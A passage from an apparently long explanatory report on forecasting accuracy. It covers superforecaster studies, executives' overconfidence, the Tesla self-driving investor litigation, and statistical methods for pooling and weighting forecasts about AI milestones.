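| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered scores (lower is better) by 8% for people working alone. Teamwork without training lowered scores by 18%, and the two together lowered them by 28%. Training helped in all four years of the tournament, by 6% to 12% each year for people working alone.

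Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last. The superforecasters were the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, 60 people whom the project put into five teams of 12. This part of the project was not a randomised experiment, because it left no equally good forecasters working alone for comparison. Talent, good colleagues and effort all contributed to the superforecasters' advantage, but the data can't separate their effects. Luck was not the main cause, since Mellers (2015) reports in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that top performers did not slip back towards the average in either of the following two years.

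Good habits can still produce a bad forecast. One question was whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered it as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone.

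### Frequent updating

A second analysis, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), compared the habits and abilities of 743 forecasters across 199 questions. The table shows how strongly each habit or ability correlated with accuracy. The last column is the squared correlation, or the share of the variation in accuracy that goes with each factor. The shares overlap, so they can't be added up.

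| Factor | Correlation with accuracy | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 | 24% |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 | 9% |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 5% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 5% |
| Training | 0.17 | 3% |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 1% |

The researchers randomised only teamwork and training, so people who updated often may simply have cared more. The link between updating and accuracy vanished when the researchers scored only first forecasts, so frequent updaters did better mostly because their forecasts stayed current. When people said 100% in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

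In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) studied more than 400,000 forecasts and found that the most accurate people made small, frequent revisions. Weak forecasters made large, rare ones or repeated their first answer. According to an account of the research in Scientific American, people randomly assigned to training updated in smaller, more frequent steps and became more accurate. This shows that training can change both how people update and how accurate they are, but not that the smaller steps caused the improvement.

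The same analysis asked people to rate themselves as foxes or hedgehogs, and their answers were not significantly related to accuracy. One self-rating is a crude measure, so this doesn't overturn Tetlock's finding that foxes forecast better. But that finding may not apply to AI, because many of the people who forecast AI benchmarks best relied on one big idea, that steady exponential growth would continue. A fox who balanced that idea against several reasons for a slowdown would have done worse.

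### Finance chiefs and their narrow ranges

Each quarter for ten years from 2001, researchers at Duke University asked American finance chiefs for a range with an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return over the next year. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, covers 13,346 of these ranges. The return fell inside only 36.3% of them.

The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, about a third of the 42.2 points spanned by the middle 80% of past returns. If returns follow a bell curve, a correctly centred range that narrow will contain the result about 34% of the time, which is close to what happened. The many thousands of answers are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because everyone in a given quarter was forecasting the same return and the study covers only about ten separate years of returns. Only 5–8% of the people invited replied.

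The finance chiefs' record looked worse with more years of data. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), by Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, found that their ranges contained the actual result 31.5% of the time over the whole period to 2017, and 24.0% of the time in the surveys since 2011. After a miss, finance chiefs widened their next range by an average of two points, but they needed to widen it by almost 30. By their ninth miss, they no longer widened it at all.

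The finance chiefs studied by Ben-David and colleagues had nothing to sell by giving a narrow range for the whole stock market, and they could stay anonymous, so executives' overconfidence doesn't depend on a sales motive. Their average forecast was correct, at about 5% a year, but they thought they knew the answer more precisely than they did. This kind of overconfidence therefore doesn't explain why carmakers' dates were too early. The finance chiefs who gave the narrowest ranges for the market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects, and their companies tended to invest and borrow more, though the researchers could not show that overconfidence was the cause.

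### What an early date costs in court

American law makes it hard for investors to win damages over a forecast that fails. Under a federal "safe harbour", a listed company is generally not liable for a forward-looking statement if it comes with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors can't show that the speaker knew it was false. According to the law firm Skadden (2026), judges have also ruled that investors can't reasonably rely on an optimistic forecast when the company has given them specific enough warnings.

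Tesla's investors sued in February 2023 over statements about self-driving that the company and Elon Musk had made since 2019. The investors put Musk's proceeds from share sales at about $39.4 billion, according to Stempel (2024) in *Judge Dismisses Shareholder Lawsuit Against Tesla, Musk Over Self-Driving Promises*. A judge dismissed the case but let them amend it. Three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of the amended version on 2 December 2025 in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025).

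The judges considered eight statements about when full autonomy would arrive. At least four were plainly opinions, so the investors had to allege facts suggesting that Musk did not honestly believe them, which they had not done. Tesla had repeatedly warned that the technology might take longer than planned. The judges also found that Musk's financial motive was not enough to suggest fraud, because he had sold shares after the bad news came out and needed money to buy Twitter.

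The ruling, which sets no precedent, found only that the investors had not alleged enough to continue, not that the forecasts were reasonable. The same court refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, 2026, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*). In April 2026 Tesla asked a court to dismiss a newer investors' suit, calling its allegations "nearly identical" (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*). Tesla owners have brought separate consumer cases (*Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*).

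The law deters executives from lying about their forecasts much more than from being overconfident. An executive who forecasts an early date takes little legal risk if they sincerely believe it and attach a warning, however often similar forecasts have been wrong.

### What each group gains

None of the experiments above changed what people stood to gain from an early or dramatic forecast, so the effects of those rewards have to be inferred from the errors in people's forecasts. If rewards were the main cause of those errors, each group's errors should match its incentives.

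| Group | Main rewards | Error to expect | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Funding, staff and customers | Too early | Usually too early, but OpenAI was too late on discoveries |
| Academics | Publication and citations | Too dramatic | Both 47% and 9% for jobs at high risk |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Almost none for accuracy | Careless, in no set direction | Many round numbers, mostly too late since 2022 |
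| Superforecasters | Status and paid work | Small | Small on geopolitics, large on AI |
| AI Digest respondents | Interest and a leader board | Unclear | Small on benchmarks, large on revenue |

Company leaders also know things outsiders don't, such as how good an unreleased model is. This should improve their short-range forecasts, and it may be why Dario Amodei's forecast about code fits Anthropic much better than it fits other companies. Private knowledge helps less in forecasting events that depend on regulators or rare accidents.

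Academics seldom face consequences for a forecast that turns out wrong. Most of the checks on the 47% figure came from other researchers and institutions, years after the paper had become famous. But academics also soon produced the 9% estimate, so a taste for striking numbers can't be the only influence on their forecasts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recommends open competitions, which would show who forecasts more accurately and on which subjects.

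Banks and consultancies can sell forecasts for years without anyone grading them. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 annual outlooks from 15 institutions and found that 16% named the event that later moved markets. Mouynes runs her own advisory firm, and she doesn't say how many of these events a reasonable guesser would have named. Her complaint that outlooks lack odds and deadlines is easier to verify, and it also applies to many forecasts about AI.

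Superforecasters have the clearest reason to be accurate, but the Good Judgment Project didn't pay them for accuracy. It paid $150 for the first year and $250 for the second to anyone who answered enough questions, and it recognized good forecasters on a leader board. Every group had a leader board, so we can't tell from the tournament how much competing for status helped.

How these forecasters were selected may matter more than how they were paid. Questions stayed open for an average of about 100 days, and many asked whether something dramatic would happen in that time. Choosing the people who score best on such questions tends to favour those who expect little change. This could plausibly explain their caution on AI, but nobody has tested it by selecting a second group on fast-moving subjects. On the mixed questions of ForecastBench, they have a moderate advantage over the public. Harford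 (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives their index score as 68.9 and the public's as 62.8, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.10 and 0.14.

### Do rewards explain the record?

Company leaders had similar reasons to promise early dates for cars and for AI, but their typical delay was about 2 times the forecast for cars and 1.4 times for AI. The comparison is rough because different people made most of those forecasts and the AI ones covered shorter periods. Musk, the only person in both sets, was too early on both subjects. Still, incentives alone would not explain why leaders' forecasts were so much closer for AI than for cars.

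Tesla told California's regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". The best forecasters of AI benchmarks also extended trends, but the method worked for them and failed for Musk's forecasts about cars.

OpenAI forecast significant discoveries in 2028 or later, but they came in 2026, which is also hard to explain with the theory. A defender could reasonably say that companies sometimes promise too little to beat expectations and avoid lawsuits, since companies do get sued when they miss their own financial guidance. But if incentives can explain both early and late dates, readers can't use them to decide which way to correct the next forecast.

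The XPT offers a cleaner comparison because superforecasters and experts competed for the same rewards on the same questions. The experts still gave much higher probabilities to the AI results that occurred. Knowledge of AI, or a greater willingness to expect change, explains that gap better than rewards do. The AI Digest's forecasts suggest the same, since its volunteers' benchmark forecasts were closer to the actual results than those of the XPT's participants, who could win prizes. But the volunteers were forecasting only a year ahead and had seen the models of 2024.

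LEAP comes closest to testing whether working for an AI company distorts a forecast. Technical staff at AI companies gave forecasts similar to those of academic computer scientists and economists, although many staff benefit when their employer does well. Their chief executives were more optimistic in public. The difference could come from the audience, from what the executives knew, or from the kind of person who founds a company. Asking the same executives for anonymous probabilities, as the Duke researchers asked finance chiefs, would help distinguish these explanations.

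## How can forecasts from different sources be combined?

Combining forecasts into a single probability requires a formula for averaging them and a weight for each forecaster. The weights usually matter more than the formula, and for AI there is little data from which to estimate them.

In an invented example, superforecasters and AI researchers estimate the chance that, by 1 December 2028, an AI system will do a small firm's bookkeeping for a month without a mistake that an accountant has to fix. The superforecasters put it at 10% and the researchers at 30%. On 1 December 2026, the head of an AI company said that the company's software would do this within a year.

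### Turning a date into a probability

The company leader gave a date instead of a probability, so the first step is to check how late similar promises have been. The question allows two years for something the leader promised in one. The answer will be "yes" if the delay ratio, the actual wait divided by the promised one, is 2 or less. For a leader who speaks on date s and promises something by date d, and a question that closes on date D,

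P(yes) ≈ share of comparable promises with a delay ratio of at most (D − s) / (d − s)

The obvious comparison is with the ten forecasts by AI companies and their leaders that have come true or reached their deadlines since 2023. The table also shows the dozen famous promises about self-driving cars.

| Past promises | Came true within twice the promised time | Took longer | Unclear so far | Possible share | Midpoint |
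|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (10) | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60–100% | 80% |
| Cars (12) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 17–58% | 38% |

Most of the unclear promises are still unmet but have not yet taken twice as long as promised. The midpoint is based on a guess that half of the unclear promises will be met within that time. For the bookkeeping question, the midpoint is 80%.

That is probably too high. OpenAI's forecast of significant discoveries in 2028 or later is among the ten only because it came true early, while unresolved forecasts for the same years are left out. Without OpenAI's forecast, the lowest possible share is five out of nine, or 56%.

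The car promises would have given 38%, but they are a poor guide to bookkeeping software. Such software needs no permits or vehicles, and a company can test it on thousands of old accounts in a day. The car promises might be the better comparison for a promise about robots that look after elderly people at home.

The probability also has to change as time passes. Suppose that half of comparable promises come true by a ratio of 1.5 and 80% by a ratio of 2. If the software still can't do the job on 1 June 2028, a year and a half after the promise, the chance that it will be able to by December is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60%.

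### Three ways to pool

The median is the middle forecast, here 30%. The weighted mean multiplies each probability pᵢ by a weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. With illustrative weights of 0.4 for superforecasters, 0.4 for researchers and 0.2 for the company leader,

Σ wᵢpᵢ = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.32

The third method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The weighted average is

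L = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = 0.4 × (−2.20) + 0.4 × (−0.85) + 0.2 × 1.39 = −0.94

Converting back gives 1 / (1 + e^0.94), or about 28%.

Averaging log-odds gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100% than averaging the probabilities does. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 10% with 1% and 10% with 0.1%. The mean hardly changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the log-odds average falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This helps if the person who said 0.1% has good information but hurts if that person is overconfident. A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the log-odds average 0%. Adamczewski could not use log-odds on the ESPAI because, for nearly every year, many respondents' fitted curves were practically at 0 or 1.

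The right formula depends on why the forecasters disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the mean is correct when each probability applies to a different possible situation and nobody knows which one is real. Their example is a question about "Cambridge" that could refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a similar example, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10% and the reader has no idea which to trust. Someone who thinks that only the researchers or only the company leader understands bookkeeping software has good reason to use the mean.

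### Which formula has done best

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared formulas for combining forecasts on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better. Always forecasting 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.230.

| Formula | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
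|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Average log-odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Average log-odds, pushed away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Average log-odds, pushed away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Averaging the log-odds of forecasts was more accurate than taking their median, which was more accurate than taking their mean, but the differences were small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every formula by more than switching from the mean to log-odds did.

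*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) pooled the first 30 forecasts on each question in a tournament and also found that the median generally beat the mean. In the XPT, the median was more accurate than most individuals. Both results came from crowds, however. With only three sources, the median would stay at 30% even if the company leader's probability dropped from 80% to 31%.

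The formula used to combine forecasts matters less when the forecasters are more skilled. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, tested many methods on the Good Judgment Project's geopolitical questions. For people without training, averaging the forecasts improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05, and a prediction market did better than any formula that didn't use past results. For superforecasters, the differences between such formulas were small enough to be chance, so a simple average was good enough.

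### When to push the result away from 50%

Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious, so forecasters often "extremize" them, moving them closer to 0% or 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this can help. First, someone whose best estimate should be 99% can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. Using the median avoids this problem. Second, each forecaster knows that she lacks some of the evidence and sensibly hedges, which makes the median too cautious as well. If many people say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all of their reasons could be much more confident.

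The usual correction multiplies the log-odds by a number a, which is the same as replacing the probability p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

In the first year of the Good Judgment Project's tournament, the best value of *a* for correcting the mean forecast was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question and 3.08 among the rest. The self-rated experts needed less correction, presumably because they were missing less of the evidence. The correction cut the Brier score by 21% for the experts and 29% for the others, but Baron and colleagues chose each value using the same questions they scored it on, which exaggerates the gain.

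Pushing a combined forecast away from 50% makes little sense for events that rarely happen. Sevilla's best result came from pushing away from the base rate of 36%, though nobody could have known that exact figure beforehand. In the bookkeeping example, the forecast rises or falls depending on which figure it is pushed away from. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.55, a value that worked well on the Metaculus questions, pushes the 28% forecast away from 50% and lowers it to 19%. If AI systems meet only 20% of comparable milestones on time, pushing the forecast away from 20% by the same factor raises it to 33%.

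Sometimes the average should move closer to the base rate, making it less extreme. The method in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* made this adjustment in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set, and much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. The three bookkeeping forecasts fall on both sides of the 20% base rate, so it is safer to keep their average at 28%.

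### Why shared evidence counts only once

Combining forecasts correctly requires knowing whether they are based on the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads could equally well be anything from 0% to 100%. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each correctly concludes that the next flip has a two-thirds chance of heads. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be two-thirds. If they saw different flips, the combined forecast should rise to 75% because it draws on two heads, even though each expert's own forecast is still two-thirds.

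Treating AI forecasts as independent can produce almost any answer, depending on the base rate assumed. If sources started from the same base rate and had entirely separate evidence, the correct method would be to multiply the base-rate odds by the factor by which each source had moved them. The three bookkeeping forecasts would then combine to 16% with a base rate of 50%, but to 75% with a base rate of 20%. At the lower base rate, the company leader's 80% would be very strong evidence, and the researchers' 30% would also count in favour.

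AI forecasters share most of their evidence. Superforecasters read surveys of researchers, researchers hear what company leaders say, and all of them see the same new AI models. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. The agreement adds some evidence, but less than the number of methods suggests, because ChatGPT's release could have moved all of them at once.

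Averaging limits the error from shared evidence but doesn't remove it. The plain mean of the three bookkeeping forecasts is 40%. If two commentators repeat the company leader's claim and a reader counts each as another forecast of 80%, the mean rises to 56% without any new evidence. The leader and the two commentators should together count as one forecast.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, cite research showing that forecasts from the most advanced AI models can be highly correlated, so adding a slightly weaker but different model may help more than adding another top one. In their own tests, going from two models to three helped in some comparisons, but adding a fourth and fifth brought no consistent gain.

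### How much the weights matter

The next table shows how much the combined forecast can change when the weights change but the three individual forecasts stay the same. None of the weights comes from data.

| Superforecasters (10%) | Researchers (30%) | Company leader (80%) | Weighted mean | Weighted log-odds | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 23% | 19% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 32% | 28% | 30% |
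| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 40% | 37% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 56% | 56% | 80% |

Switching between the mean and log-odds changes the answer by at most four points, while changing the weights moves it by more than 30. As the weights change, the weighted median jumps from one group's forecast to another's, which is another reason not to use it for three sources. Reporting only "32%" hides how much the result depends on these choices, so it is better to give the three forecasts and the weights too.

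### Estimating weights from resolved questions

In principle, an analyst can use past questions to decide how much weight to give each source. For each resolved question, the analyst records every source's probability and the outcome, then finds the weights that would have given the combined forecast the lowest Brier score. These weights have to be tested on different questions, because they will always look good on the questions used to choose them.

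Learning weights from past questions works when there is enough data. Peng and colleagues combined AI forecasters in pairs, leaving out the best single model in each group, and checked how often a pair matched or beat that model. Pairs with learned weights did so 28% of the time, compared with 6% for pairs with equal weights. The models in each group had more than 1,000 forecasts in common, and the researchers used about half to learn the weights and the rest to test them. Some forecasts in the two halves came from the same combined question, which may have made the learned weights look better than they were.

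*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reports the prevailing view that simple averages usually beat more complex models, which need large data sets. Human forecasters rarely provide that much data. Even with hundreds of geopolitical questions, Satopää and colleagues found that a correction learned from past results could add noise to long-range forecasts, probably because it was fitted to chance patterns.

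AI questions are fewer, and their outcomes tend to move together, as the XPT's did. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With 36 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Adding more questions of the same kind could never raise it above 3.3.

The XPT shows how fitting weights to past results can go wrong. The experts were closer on all four of its AI results, so the best-fitting weights are 1 for the experts and 0 for the superforecasters. If none of the four had happened, the same forecasts would have produced the opposite weights.

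Company leaders' forecasts are also harder to test, because their past probabilities have to be calculated from their delay ratios. Testing the 80% on the same ten promises that produced it would be circular. A fair test would convert each promised date into a probability using only promises that had already come due when the leader spoke, which would leave almost no data for the early promises.

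Two precautions make it safer to fit weights to a small sample. The first is to test the weights on a whole family of questions that wasn't used to choose them, such as robotics or company revenue. Leaving out one language-model benchmark isn't enough, because the sample still includes several that moved with it. The second is to move only partway from equal weights to the fitted ones. Halfway between equal weights and the XPT result is 0.25 for superforecasters and 0.75 for experts. If the researchers in the bookkeeping example count as experts, those weights give 25% before adding the company leader, compared with 20% from equal weights and 30% from the fitted ones.
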